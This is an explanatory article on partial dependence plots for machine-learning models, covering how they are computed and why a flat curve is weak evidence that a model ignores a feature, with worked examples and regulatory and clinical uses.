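# Partial dependence plots as a test of whether a model uses a feature

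## What the plot is and what it is asked to show

A partial dependence plot shows how a trained model's average output changes as one of its inputs varies. Statisticians and data scientists use it for models that are too complicated to read directly, such as neural networks or sums of hundreds of decision trees. For a model that predicts disease risk, the horizontal axis might run from age 20 to 80. The height of the curve at 50 is the average risk the model predicts when we set the age of every patient in the dataset to 50 and leave their other measurements unchanged.

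A feature is a measured property of an input, such as age in a patient record or length in a text. The fitted model, written $f$, is the function that training produces. It takes all the features of one input and returns an output, such as a price, a probability or a score. The dataset is a table with one row per input and one column per feature.

People usually use the plot to check whether a model's output responds to a feature. For example, a reviewer of an insurance pricing model may want to know whether the price responds to the driver's age. The reviewer concludes that it does if the curve slopes, and that the model doesn't use age if the curve is flat. How far either conclusion holds depends on what "responds" means, and people use the word for at least three different claims.

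### Three claims about a feature

The narrowest claim is about the function alone. A model uses a feature if there are two inputs that differ only in that feature and get different outputs from the model. In symbols, with $c$ for the values of all the other features, the model uses feature $j$ if there are values $v$, $v'$ and $c$ such that

$$f(v, c) \neq f(v', c).$$

A single pair of inputs that differ only in the feature but get different outputs is enough to show that the model uses it, however small the difference in output and however odd the inputs. A rent model uses the floor even if the floor's only effect is to add one cent for flats on the thirteenth. If the model is a short formula, one can look for the feature in it. With a black box, one would have to search for such a pair, and a complete search is hopeless because twenty yes/no features allow about a million different inputs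 and a single continuous feature allows infinitely many.

A stricter claim is that the model uses the feature on inputs that could occur in practice, which may be the only inputs a reviewer cares about. For example, a hospital model might change its output with the number of past pregnancies, but only for patients under five. That model uses the feature by the definition above, but no real patient will ever get a different prediction because of it.

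Whether a model uses a feature is a separate question from whether the feature matters in the world. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, recount a well-known case from Caruana and colleagues (2015), in which a model learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of complications. The model did use asthma, and did so on realistic patients, but asthma does not protect anyone. Patients with asthma tended to receive more aggressive care, which the model did not account for. A model can also ignore a feature that matters. If a table has one column for weight in kilograms and another for weight in pounds, a model can ignore either column completely, though weight may matter a great deal.

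### The definition and the calculation

Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, introduced the plot in the same article that set out gradient boosting, a method that builds a model as a sum of many small decision trees, where each new tree corrects errors that the earlier ones left. Such sums predict well and nobody can read them, so Friedman wanted a picture. The difficulty is that $f$ depends on many features, while a graph has room for one or two. One can hold the other features at particular values and plot $f$ against the remaining one, but a different choice of values may give a different curve. Friedman's solution was to average over the other features:

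$$PD_j(v) = E\big[f(v, X_{-j})\big] = \int f(v, x_{-j})\, p(x_{-j})\, dx_{-j}.$$

Here $X_{-j}$ is all the features except feature $j$, and $p$ is their distribution in the whole population, which is the same at every point of the curve. To compute the curve's height at age 80, Friedman's formula averages over everybody's blood pressure, including that of twenty-year-olds.

Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so in practice the $n$ rows of a dataset stand in for it and the integral becomes a mean:

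$$\widehat{PD}_j(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f\big(v, x_{-j}^{(i)}\big),$$

where $x_{-j}^{(i)}$ is row $i$ without feature $j$. As a procedure:

1. Choose the feature and a list of values for it, the grid.
2. Copy the dataset and overwrite the feature's column with the first grid value in every row. Leave the other columns alone.
3. Run the model on all the altered rows.
4. Average the outputs. This average is the height of the curve at the first grid value.
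5. Do the same for each remaining grid value and join the points.

Suppose the model is $f = 2a + 3b$ and the dataset has three rows, in which $b$ is 1, 2 and 6. To plot the partial dependence on $a$, we overwrite $a$ with 0, then 1, then 2.

| Value written into $a$ | Output, row with $b=1$ | Output, row with $b=2$ | Output, row with $b=6$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 6 | 18 | 9 |
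| 1 | 5 | 8 | 20 | 11 |
| 2 | 7 | 10 | 22 | 13 |

The curve goes through 9, 11 and 13, with a slope of 2, the coefficient of $a$ in the formula. The feature $b$ affects only the line's height. Friedman showed that when the chosen feature enters any model as a separate term, the curve recovers that term up to a constant.

The binned average plot looks similar but is calculated differently. It leaves $a$ unchanged, groups the rows by its value, and averages the model's output within each group. If the three rows above have $a = 0$, $a = 1$ and $a = 2$ respectively, the binned averages are 3, 8 and 22. These rise far more steeply than a slope of 2, because $b$ rises along with $a$ in these rows and the plot mixes their effects.

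Partial dependence is computed the same way for categorical features as for numeric ones. In the chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* of the textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Christoph Molnar computes the partial dependence of a bike rental model on the season by relabelling every day in the dataset as summer and averaging the predicted rentals, then doing the same for the other three seasons, which gives a plot with four bars. For a classifier, the height of a bar or curve is the average predicted probability of one class, and a model with several classes has one curve per class.

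The procedure does not retrain the model or use the true outcomes, so the curve does not show whether the model is accurate. Molnar describes the curve as causal for the model, though not necessarily for the world, because the analyst intervenes on the feature and observes the prediction. According to Friedman, tools of this kind give information about the underlying relationship to the extent that the fitted function resembles the true one. Evidence of that resemblance has to come from outside the plot, for instance from the model's accuracy on fresh data, and even an accurate model may have picked up an association like the one with asthma.

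Friedman called the average a useful summary when the shape of the curve does not depend too strongly on the other features. He thought a collection of such plots would rarely depict the whole function but could often give helpful clues about it. For models with many features, he recommended first ranking the features by a measure of relevance and then plotting those near the top. In this workflow, the analyst already has reason to think that the model relies on a feature, and draws the curve to learn its shape rather than to rule the feature out if the curve is flat.

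### Grid, centring and cost

The curve is computed only at the grid values, and the line between them is a guess. Analysts usually space the values evenly over the feature's range or draw them from the data. Either choice can miss parts of the model's behavior, as Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker (2026) illustrate with two examples in *WOODELF++*. In the first, a model of television ratings predicts a sharp spike in viewers between 11:30 and 13:00, but a plot with points at 6:00, 10:00, 14:00 and 18:00 doesn't show it. In the second, a fraud model might learn that people who leave the annual salary field at its default of 60,000 are more likely to commit fraud, and even a thousand grid points could skip that value.

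For models made of decision trees, the curve can be computed exactly. A decision tree sends an input left or right at each split by comparing a feature with a threshold, so its output can change only when a feature crosses one of those thresholds. Computing the curve once between each pair of neighbouring thresholds is therefore enough. Wettenstein and colleagues call the result a full partial dependence plot. For the transaction amount in a large fraud dataset, 66 points reproduced the whole step function, whereas 100 evenly spaced points did not recover its exact jumps. Neural networks have no such list of thresholds, so the choice of grid for them remains a matter of judgement.

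The ends of the grid also need care, because the data are often sparse there. In Molnar's bike example, predicted rentals fall as wind speed rises but stop falling between 25 and 35 km/h, where there are few training days. He suspects that the model could not learn anything meaningful in that range. Marks along the axis, one per data point, show the reader where the data are sparse.

Many programs centre the curve by subtracting the model's mean prediction on the dataset from every height. In the small example, where $a$ is 0, 1 and 2 in the three rows, the mean prediction is 11 and the centred curve runs through −2, 0 and 2. Centring makes it easier to compare curves for several features on one scale. It shifts the whole curve up or down without changing its shape, so it doesn't affect whether the curve is flat.

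The plain calculation runs the model once for every row at every grid point, and repeats this for each feature. The fraud dataset in Wettenstein and colleagues' experiments has 472,432 rows and 397 features, so with 100 grid points per feature the calculation would take nearly 19 billion runs of the model.

Friedman gave a shortcut for trees. The program walks down each tree once per grid value. At a split on the chosen feature, it follows the branch that matches the grid value. At a split on any other feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the fraction of training rows that went that way. The height of the curve is the weighted average of the outputs at the ends of the branches. The Python library scikit-learn, probably the most widely used software for these plots, offers both methods. According to scikit-learn's *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation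 plots*, it uses the shortcut ("recursion") by default for the tree models that support it and the overwriting procedure ("brute") for everything else.

This default can mislead somebody who wants to test whether a model uses a feature. Suppose there are six training rows with two yes/no features. Among the three rows with $a = 0$, $b$ is 1 once; among the three rows with $a = 1$, $b$ is 1 twice. A tree splits on $a$ first, then on $b$ on both sides, and outputs $b$, so the function ignores $a$. Overwriting correctly gives a flat line at 1/2. The shortcut gives 1/3 at $a = 0$ and 2/3 at $a = 1$, because the fractions below the first split come only from the three rows on that side. If the tree split on $b$ alone, it would compute the same function, but the shortcut would give a flat line. Wettenstein and colleagues credit Liu and colleagues (2025) with showing that the shortcut can give different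 explanations for trees that compute the same function. scikit-learn's developers also warn that the two methods will likely disagree when features are correlated. A slope from the shortcut therefore doesn't prove that the model uses the feature, and it is safer to switch to "brute" despite the extra computation.

Partial dependence curves have recently come to require much less computation. WOODELF++ computes the exact curve for tree ensembles, which combine many trees, without running the model on every altered row. It treats each feature as a switch that sets the feature to the grid value when on and leaves it at its value in the data when off. Every path from the top of a tree to one of its ends becomes a short logical condition on the switches, with a weight. The centred height for a feature is the value of all these weighted conditions with only that feature's switch on, minus their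 value with every switch off. Because the program processes the dataset once and reuses the result for all grid values, the running time grows with the number of rows plus the number of grid points, rather than with their product.

Wettenstein and colleagues timed their program, WOODELF++, on a model of 100 trees with a maximum depth of 6. For all 397 features of the fraud data at five grid points each, scikit-learn's exact method took 58.5 minutes and WOODELF++ took 14.5 seconds. At 100 grid points, they estimated 19 hours for scikit-learn and measured 14.8 seconds for WOODELF++. FastPD, the earlier tree method by Liu and colleagues, took 99 seconds in both cases. The developers ran these benchmarks themselves, but they checked their outputs against scikit-learn's. The approximate shortcut in scikit-learn was still slightly faster than the approximate mode of WOODELF++, at 3.3 seconds against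 4.6, but speed is no longer much of a reason to accept the approximation for trees. Other kinds of model still need one prediction per row for each grid point, and analysts often reduce the number by averaging over a sample of the rows.

### Who relies on it

Insurance regulators in the United States use partial dependence plots to check pricing models. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate, publishes guidance on the predictive models behind car and home insurance rates. NAIC's *Appendix B-Trees* (2022), which covers models made of decision trees, lists the items a regulator needs to begin a review. These include at least one plot for each predictor variable, showing its relationship to the quantity the model predicts. The accepted types are partial dependence plots, accumulated local effects plots, which add up small local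 changes in the prediction, and Shapley plots, which divide each prediction among the features. The insurer should explain why the relationship is reasonable for variables of concern, and if it has no rational explanation, the regulator may look more closely.

Other items in the appendix call for plots that agree with the expected direction of the relationship, and suggest looking for large jumps in the average prediction between neighbouring values of a variable. These items are guidance, and NAIC states that not every item is required for every filing. But NAIC (2025) attached the parent white paper and all its adopted appendices to its draft Model Review Manual, and proposed there to concentrate its staff's reviews on the top 20 insurance groups and on third-party vendors that operate in ten or more states.

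The wording of the request for plots confuses two of the claims above. The regulator is to obtain plots of how each variable relates to the target, a real-world quantity such as the frequency of insurance claims. A partial dependence plot relates the variable to the model's prediction, as the glossary of the same appendix correctly defines it. If the model is wrong about young drivers, the plot will reproduce the mistake. NAIC covers part of this gap with separate items. It suggests comparing average predictions with average observed losses for variables of interest, and it asks for measures of variable importance alongside the curves. It also cautions that partial dependence calculations assume the variables are independent.

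The plot has a similar role in clinical research. In their primer, Padmanabhan and colleagues recommend it for showing how one variable affects predicted risk across a population, and for spotting trends that a doctor would find surprising. As an example, they fitted a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to 1,189 heart disease records. One feature was ST depression, a change in the electrocardiogram during exercise that can indicate poor blood supply to the heart. The average predicted risk climbs gradually at mild depression, then steeply beyond 2 mm, and levels off at about 0.7 above 3 mm. They find this broadly in line with what cardiologists would expect, but add that such agreement does not establish clinical validity, since they held back no data to test the model. They advise against the plot when features are highly correlated, when interactions are strong, when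 the dataset is small, or when the question is causal, which excludes a good part of clinical data.

All these users mainly look at curves that rise or fall. In 2018, Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy proposed an importance score that formalizes the habit of reading a flat curve as a negative result. For a numerical feature, the score is the standard deviation of the curve's heights over the feature's distinct values. The curve through 9, 11 and 13 scores 2, and a flat curve scores 0. Molnar, who describes the score in his chapter, advises care with it because a feature can have a flat curve and still be very important to the predictions if it acts mainly through interactions, where its effect depends on the value of another feature.

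## How averaging removes interactions

A feature that acts mainly through interactions can have a flat curve because averaging over the rows removes the interactions. We can see exactly what the average removes by writing the model as a sum of simpler functions.

### Splitting a model into terms

We can write a model with three features as a sum of eight terms:

$$f = g_0 + g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2) + g_3(x_3) + g_{12}(x_1,x_2) + g_{13}(x_1,x_3) + g_{23}(x_2,x_3) + g_{123}(x_1,x_2,x_3).$$

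The constant $g_0$ is the average output. The next three terms are main effects, each a function of one feature. The rest are interactions. For example, $g_{12}$ is the joint effect of features 1 and 2 beyond the sum of their separate effects. With $p$ features there are $2^p$ terms, and in an additive model all the interaction terms are zero. Statisticians call this sum the functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) decomposition, which is different from the ANOVA significance test.

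The terms are not yet unique, since one could move part of $g_1$ into $g_{12}$ without changing the sum. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) describes how the standard version of the decomposition, which Hooker published in 2004, makes them unique. This version assumes that the features are independent and requires every term except the constant to average to zero over each of its features. For $g_{12}$, this means that averaging over feature 2 gives zero at any fixed value of feature 1, and the same holds with the two features swapped.

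These rules lead to a formula for each term. According to the recipe in *PDD-SHAP* (2022), we subtract all the smaller terms from $f$ and average over the features that do not appear in the term we want:

$$g_0 = E[f(X)], \qquad g_j(v) = E[f(v, X_{-j})] - g_0,$$

$$g_{jk}(v,w) = E[f(v,w,X_{-jk})] - g_j(v) - g_k(w) - g_0.$$

The expectation in the formula for $g_j$ is the partial dependence curve. The main effect of a feature is therefore its centred curve, which is the partial dependence curve minus the average output.

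We can also see in the calculation where the interactions disappear. Suppose we fix feature 1 at $v$ and average the eight-term sum over the other two features. Averaging doesn't change $g_0$ or $g_1(v)$, because neither depends on those features. The other six terms, $g_2$, $g_3$, $g_{23}$, $g_{12}$, $g_{13}$ and $g_{123}$, each contain at least one feature besides feature 1, so they average to zero whatever the value of $v$, leaving $g_0 + g_1(v)$.

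*REPID* (Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio, 2022) applies the same expansion to a single row. The row's centred curve is the main effect plus that row's own interaction terms, so the interactions disappear only when we average the rows.

For a linear model, nothing disappears. As *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) works out, $\beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2$ splits into a constant and the main effects $\beta_1(x_1-\mu_1)$ and $\beta_2(x_2-\mu_2)$, where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the features' means, and the interaction is zero. A product of two independent features splits differently:

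$$x_1x_2 = \mu_1\mu_2 + \mu_2(x_1-\mu_1) + \mu_1(x_2-\mu_2) + (x_1-\mu_1)(x_2-\mu_2).$$

The curve for $x_1$ keeps only the first two terms, the constant and the main effect of $x_1$, so its slope is the mean of $x_2$. The last term doesn't affect either curve. We could add a thousand times $(x_1-\mu_1)(x_2-\mu_2)$ to any model of these features without changing any one-feature curve. All the one-feature curves together therefore determine only the additive part of a model.

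Real features are rarely independent. The overwriting procedure pairs every grid value with every row, which makes the plotted feature independent of the others, but the others stay correlated with each other. Because of these correlations, interactions between three or more features can leave a remainder in the curve. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) notes that the decomposition still makes sense when the real features are not independent, as long as we compute the averages as if they were. The drawback is that the model then runs on combinations of values that may never occur.

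### What the average recovers

Friedman identified two kinds of model for which the curve has the right shape. Neither result requires the features to be independent. In the first kind, the feature enters as a separate term, so that $f = h(x_j) + r(x_{-j})$, where $r$ is any function of the remaining features. Averaging gives

$$PD_j(v) = h(v) + E[r(X_{-j})].$$

The expectation is a single number, so the curve is $h$ shifted up or down. In the second kind, the feature enters as a separate factor, so that $f = h(x_j)\cdot r(x_{-j})$. Then

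$$PD_j(v) = h(v)\cdot E[r(X_{-j})],$$

and the curve is $h$ stretched or shrunk by a constant factor.

Friedman's article includes an example of the additive case, in which he modelled the income of 9,409 shopping mall customers in the San Francisco Bay Area from 13 other questionnaire answers. Trees with a single split each use only one feature, so a sum of such trees is an additive model. The additive model's average error was 0.60 times that of the best constant guess, and trees with six end points only lowered this to 0.59. He therefore kept the additive model, which the curves describe completely. For example, predicted income peaks at ages 45 to 54 whatever a customer's other answers.

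The multiplicative result covers models such as one that calculates an insurance price by multiplying a base rate by a factor for age and a factor for area. This model has interactions, since being young adds more dollars in an expensive area. But all the factors are positive, so the average area factor is positive too, and the curve for age has the same shape as the age factor.

According to Friedman, the curve describes the variation completely in both cases. In the multiplicative case, this holds only if $E[r(X_{-j})]$ is not zero. If it is negative, the curve is $h$ upside down. If it is zero, the curve is flat whatever the shape of $h$. This happens with $f = x_1x_2$ on a dataset of two rows, where $x_2 = -1$ in one and $x_2 = 1$ in the other. When we overwrite $x_1$ with 0, 1 and 2, the outputs are 0, −1 and −2 in the first row and 0, 1 and 2 in the second, so the average is always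 0. Such cases arise easily because data scientists often shift features to a mean of zero before training, and a model that multiplies two such features has flat curves for both.

### An effect that cancels completely

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2014), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, constructed an example in which the strongest effect in a model vanishes from the plot. They generated an outcome from three independent features, each uniformly distributed between −1 and 1:

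$$Y = 0.2X_1 - 5X_2 + 10X_2\cdot[X_3 \ge 0] + \text{noise}.$$

The bracket equals 1 if $X_3$ is zero or more and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model is the formula without the noise. In rows with negative $X_3$, the third term is zero, so the slope for $X_2$ is −5. In all other rows, the slope is −5 + 10 = 5. If $X_2$ goes from −1 to 1, the output therefore falls by 10 in half of the rows and rises by 10 in the other half.

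The following table shows the outputs as we overwrite $X_2$. It leaves out $0.2X_1$, which averages zero.

| Value written into $X_2$ | Output, rows with $X_3 < 0$ | Output, rows with $X_3 \ge 0$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 5 | −5 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −5 | 5 | 0 |

In symbols,

$$PD_2(v) = 0.2\,E[X_1] - 5v + 10v\cdot P(X_3 \ge 0) = 0 - 5v + 10v\cdot 0.5 = 0.$$

$X_2$ has no main effect, even though the formula for $Y$ includes the term $-5X_2$. The two terms with $X_2$ combine into $5X_2\cdot s$, where $s$ is 1 if $X_3$ is zero or more and −1 otherwise. Both factors average zero, so this is a pure interaction, and $X_3$ has no main effect either. Only $X_1$, which can change the output by at most 0.4, has a sloping curve. The importance score that Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy based on the spread of the curve would be highest for $X_1$ and zero for the other two features.

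Friedman had suggested a check that would catch this. It measures how well the partial dependence on the feature and the partial dependence on all the other features jointly, added or multiplied together, reproduce the model's output. In this example, the first is zero and the second is $0.2X_1$, which has a correlation of only about 0.04 with the output, so the two summaries miss almost all of the model's variation.

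Goldstein and colleagues also ran the example on a gradient boosting model trained on 1,000 generated observations. They chose the number of trees by cross-validation (testing each choice on held-out data) and set the interaction depth to 3, which lets one tree combine up to three features. The partial dependence curve for $X_2$ was flat enough to suggest no meaningful association with the predictions, but a scatterplot of $X_2$ against $Y$ showed an obvious one. When they plotted a separate curve for each row, the predictions rose roughly linearly in some rows and fell in others as $X_2$ increased.

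The curve is unlikely to be perfectly flat in a sample of this size. The share of 1,000 rows with $X_3 \ge 0$ typically differs from one half by about 1.6 percentage points, which would give the curve a slope of about 0.16 or −0.16. That is tiny compared with the slopes of 5 and −5 for individual rows.

A binned average plot of the predictions would not have helped. Because the features are independent, the rows that naturally have $X_2 = 0.8$ have the same mix of $X_3$ values as the whole dataset, so their outputs cancel in the same way. The scatterplot works because it shows individual points rather than averages.

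### The same model averaged over another population

The curve in this example is flat only because half of the rows have $X_3 \ge 0$. If the share of such rows is $q$, the slope of the curve is $-5 + 10q$.

| Share of rows with $X_3 \ge 0$ | Slope of the curve for $X_2$ |
|---|---|
| 0% | −5 |
| 30% | −2 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 2 |
| 100% | 5 |

The model is the same in every line of the table, but averaging over a population with a 70% share gives a rising curve, and averaging over one with a 30% share gives a falling curve. Both curves are computed correctly. They differ because each describes the model together with a population. No row in either population has a slope of 2 or −2.

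In *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, Grömping (2020) derives the same dependence for the ordinary regression formula with a product term, $\beta_0 + \beta_1x_1 + \beta_2x_2 + \beta_3x_1x_2$. The curve for $x_2$ is a straight line with slope $\beta_2 + \beta_3\mu_1$, where $\mu_1$ is the mean of $x_1$. In her example, $\beta_2$ is −0.5, $\beta_3$ is 0.1 and $\mu_1$ is 10, so the curve rises with a slope of 0.5 even though $\beta_2$ is negative. The same model's curve would be flat in a population where $x_1$ averages 5 and would fall in one where it averages 2.

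Grömping also considers a linear model without the product term. When fitted to data from the full formula, this model has a coefficient of 0.5 for $x_2$, so its curve is identical to the correct model's. A reader who has only the curve can't tell whether the model contains the interaction.

The rows used for the plot don't have to be the ones the model was trained on, as Grömping points out. An insurer might compute its plots on customers from the whole country and submit them to a state regulator. If the state's customers differ from the national ones in a feature that interacts with age, their curve for age could be steeper, flatter or reversed. It is safest to compute the plot on the population in question and to state which rows were used.

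An attacker can also change the partial dependence curve by tampering with the dataset, without touching the model, because the estimate is computed from both. *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning* (2021) describes attacks of this kind.

### Why the curve for the other feature is flat too

Since $X_3$ determines whether the output rises or falls with $X_2$, one might hope to see at least its effect in a plot. Its curve, however, is

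$$PD_3(w) = 0.2\,E[X_1] - 5\,E[X_2] + 10\,E[X_2]\cdot[w \ge 0],$$

which is zero for every $w$ because $X_1$ and $X_2$ both average zero. When $X_3$ crosses zero, the output of a row jumps by $10X_2$. That is a jump upwards in rows with positive $X_2$ and downwards in rows with negative $X_2$, and the jumps cancel.

Goldstein and colleagues found the same in their fitted model. The curve for $X_3$ was flat on average, although predictions for individual rows changed sharply where $X_3$ was within about 0.025 of zero.

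The share of rows with $X_3 \ge 0$ determines the slope for $X_2$ but doesn't affect the curve for $X_3$, because the procedure overwrites a feature's own column when computing its curve. Only the distribution of the other features matters. To make the effect of $X_3$ visible, we would have to change the distribution of $X_2$. If $X_2$ ranged from 0 to 1 instead of from −1 to 1, its mean would be 0.5 and the curve for $X_3$ would jump by 5 at zero.

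### Cancellation and distortion

The effects cancel completely only when the rises in some rows' output exactly balance the falls in others'. Usually they don't, and the curve then has a slope that may fit few of the rows or none. The test function that Herbinger and colleagues designed for *REPID* is an example. Its slope for $x_2$ depends on the sign of $x_1$ and on a yes/no feature $x_3$, and is −8, 0, 8 or 16, each for a quarter of the rows. The curve has the average slope, 4, which is too shallow for half of the rows. It also wrongly suggests a rise for the other half, where the output stays constant for one quarter of the rows and falls for another.

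If the output changes in the same direction in every row, the effects can't cancel, because an average of positive slopes is positive. The curve then has the right direction, and the interaction affects only its size. Another example in Friedman's article is close to this case. He predicted the titanium content of 13,317 garnets from their other chemical concentrations and the geological setting. Interactions were important, since an additive model had 0.57 times the error of the best constant guess, while trees with six end points had 0.43 times. The two most influential features were gallium and zirconium. When either was at its lowest values, the prediction hardly depended on the other, and the dependence grew as the first increased. The single-feature curve for gallium averages over all levels of zirconium, so it overstates the effect of gallium in garnets with little zirconium and understates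 it in those with a lot.

The curve can also show the wrong direction for some inputs in trained models. Goldstein and colleagues trained a small neural network on about 5,000 Portuguese white wines to predict tasters' scores from 11 chemical measurements. The partial dependence curve for pH rises in a straight line. Predicted scores generally follow this trend for high-alcohol wines, but for many low-alcohol wines they fall as pH increases, at least over the range where such wines exist in the data. A winemaker who relied on the curve and raised the pH of a low-alcohol wine could easily lower its predicted score.

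When the curves for individual rows have different shapes, their average can have a shape that matches none of them. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues show this with a model of bike rentals, in which the hour of the day has a different effect on working days than on other days. The overall curve averages the two patterns, weighted by how many days of each kind are in the dataset, so adding a holiday season to the data would change the curve even if the model stayed the same.

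## What a flat curve does and does not show

If a partial dependence curve has different heights at two values of a feature, the model uses the feature. A flat curve is much weaker evidence that the model does not use it, because cancelling interactions can flatten the curve of a feature the model uses, as can several more ordinary causes.

### Why a slope is proof

Take two grid values $v$ and $v'$. Both heights are averages over the same $n$ rows, so we can subtract them row by row:

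$$\widehat{PD}_j(v)-\widehat{PD}_j(v')=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[f\big(v,x_{-j}^{(i)}\big)-f\big(v',x_{-j}^{(i)}\big)\Big].$$

If changing feature $j$ from $v$ to $v'$ left the model's output the same in every row, the partial dependence curve would have the same height at both values. So if the heights differ, the output changes in at least one row. The two versions of that row differ only in feature $j$ and get different outputs, so the model uses the feature by definition.

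At least one row's output changes by at least as much as the curve does, because an average can't exceed the largest number that goes into it. If the average predicted rent is 40 euros higher on the fifth floor than on the second, the predicted rent of at least one flat rises by 40 euros or more. The program has already computed the outputs for every row, so it can report which flat that is.

The proof requires a deterministic model and the same rows at every grid value. If the model's output varies from run to run, or if the program draws a new sample of rows for each grid value, the curve can vary even for a feature that the model ignores. The proof also doesn't cover scikit-learn's shortcut for trees. It shows only that the model uses the feature for at least one row, and when features are correlated, that row may be one that could never occur.

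A model that ignores a feature always has a flat curve for it, but so do many models that use the feature, because nonzero brackets can still add up to zero, as 10 and −10 do. The simulated example with slopes of 5 and −5 is one such model.

### Models for which a flat curve is enough

Suppose we know that the model is additive in the plotted feature, so that $f = h(x_j) + r(x_{-j})$. The curve is then $h$ plus a constant. If it has the same height at $v$ and $v'$, then $h(v) = h(v')$, and changing the feature from $v$ to $v'$ doesn't change the model's output on any input, whether or not the input is in the dataset. This holds even if the other features interact with each other. Linear regressions without product terms are always additive in this way, as are sums of trees with a single split each.

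We can't tell from the curve whether the condition holds. Goldstein and colleagues point out that a partial dependence plot can't show that a model is additive. In their example, they generated data from $Y = X_1^2 + X_2 + \text{noise}$ and fitted a model that could also include a function of the product $X_1X_2$. They had to draw a separate curve for each row of data to see that this extra term contributed little.

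Some training programs let the analyst require that a model's output never falls as a feature rises. Molnar's chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* recommends such constraints to reduce the risk of misreading the plot. With this constraint, changes in output for different rows can't cancel out in the average, so if the curve has the same height at the feature's lowest and highest values, the output is constant between them for every row of the dataset. The model may still respond to the feature in rows outside the dataset. For example, a pricing model that uses engine size only for drivers under 20 will have a flat curve for engine size on a dataset of older drivers.

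### Effects that are too rare or too narrow

Most models that people want to inspect are neither additive nor monotone, so a flat curve has several possible explanations even when nothing cancels. One is that the effect occurs in few rows. Suppose a credit model scores applicants from 0 to 100 and deducts 10 points for self-employment, but only from applicants over 75, who make up 1% of the dataset. When we overwrite everybody's employment status, the outputs of 99% of the rows stay the same. The average falls by

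$$0.01 \times 10 = 0.1,$$

for example from 62.4 to 62.3. Hardly anyone would notice this on a plot, although 10 points could easily decide whether a 76-year-old gets a loan.

The difference of 0.1 still proves that the model uses employment status, but a reader has to look at the numbers to notice it. The difference can disappear completely if the program averages over only a sample of the rows. Inglis, Parnell and Hurley (2022) describe *vivid*, an R package that measures interactions using partial dependence and by default uses at most 500 rows. If a rule affects one row in a thousand, a random sample of 500 has about a 61% chance of containing no affected row, in which case the curve is exactly flat.

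An effect can also fall between two grid points if it is common but limited to a narrow range of the feature, like the default salary of 60,000 in the fraud example. Suppose the grid points for salary are 1,000 apart and the model treats salaries within a band 200 wide differently. If the band could be anywhere, there is a one in five chance that a grid point falls inside it. If none does, the curve is exactly flat there, however many rows we average over and however large the effect is.

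Coarse grids are common because they save time. For large datasets, Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018), in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, suggest using only the deciles of the feature's distinct values, which cut the ordered values into ten equal groups. An effect that covers nearly a tenth of these values can then fall between two neighbouring grid points. A finer grid helps, as does adding values where the model is likely to behave differently, such as form defaults, legal age limits and round numbers.

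### Saturated outputs and wide axes

For a classifier, the curve usually shows a probability, which can't go above 1. Many classifiers first compute the log-odds, $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, which can be any number, and then convert them into the probability $p$. The same change in log-odds can have a large or tiny effect on the probability, depending on where it starts. In this table, the feature always adds 2 to the log-odds:

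| Log-odds before | Probability before | Probability after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.999 | 0.006 |

If the predicted probability is close to 1 for most rows, the curve looks flat even when the feature shifts every row's log-odds in the same direction. In extreme cases, rounding makes the curve exactly flat. In single-precision arithmetic, which is common in neural networks, log-odds of 18 round to a probability of exactly 1, so raising them to 20 does not change the prediction.

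One remedy is to plot the log-odds, as the vivid package does by default for classifiers with two classes. The curve for the feature in the table would then rise by 2 whatever the rows' starting probabilities. Which scale is better depends on the purpose. If a hospital acts whenever the predicted probability of recovery is above 0.9, a rise from 0.993 to 0.999 doesn't change its decision. But an insurer would care that the predicted risk of not recovering falls to about a seventh of its previous level.

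A ceiling in the training data can also flatten the curve. In the Boston housing dataset, median home prices stop at 50,000 dollars, and Goldstein and colleagues warn of possible ceiling effects in models trained on it. A model trained only on prices up to the cap is unlikely to predict higher ones, so a feature that raises prices in expensive areas may barely change its predictions there. The curve would then describe the model correctly, even though the feature affects actual prices.

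Finally, the curve may only look flat because the vertical axis covers too wide a range. On a plot 10 cm high with an axis from 0 to 100, the drop of 0.1 in the credit example is a tenth of a millimetre. Analysts often plot several features on the same scale to compare them, which makes the other curves look flat next to the steepest one.

An example from Inglis and colleagues shows how easily one could dismiss a feature in this way. They trained a gradient boosting model on the Boston data and drew the curves for five features. The share of lower-status residents and the number of rooms had the clearest effects, and predicted prices also fell with distance from employment centres before levelling off. They described the curves for the other two, nitrogen oxide pollution and crime, as generally flat. Yet the strongest interaction they measured was between pollution and the share of lower-status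 residents, and their joint plot of the two shows the predicted price falling as pollution rises.

### Scoring features by how flat their curves are

We can avoid the problem with the axis by calculating how much the curve varies. Greenwell and colleagues' importance score, the standard deviation of the curve's heights, does this. For a numerical feature with $k$ distinct values $v_1, \dots, v_k$, the formula is

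$$i(x_j)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{m=1}^{k}\Big(\widehat{PD}_j(v_m)-\overline{PD}_j\Big)^2},$$

where $\overline{PD}_j$ is the mean of the $k$ heights. For a categorical feature, the score is the highest bar minus the lowest, divided by four, which is a rule of thumb for estimating a standard deviation from a range. The two formulas don't fit together well. If the average output is 0 for "no" and 1 for "yes", the feature scores 0.71 when the analyst stores it as a number and 0.25 when they store it as a category.

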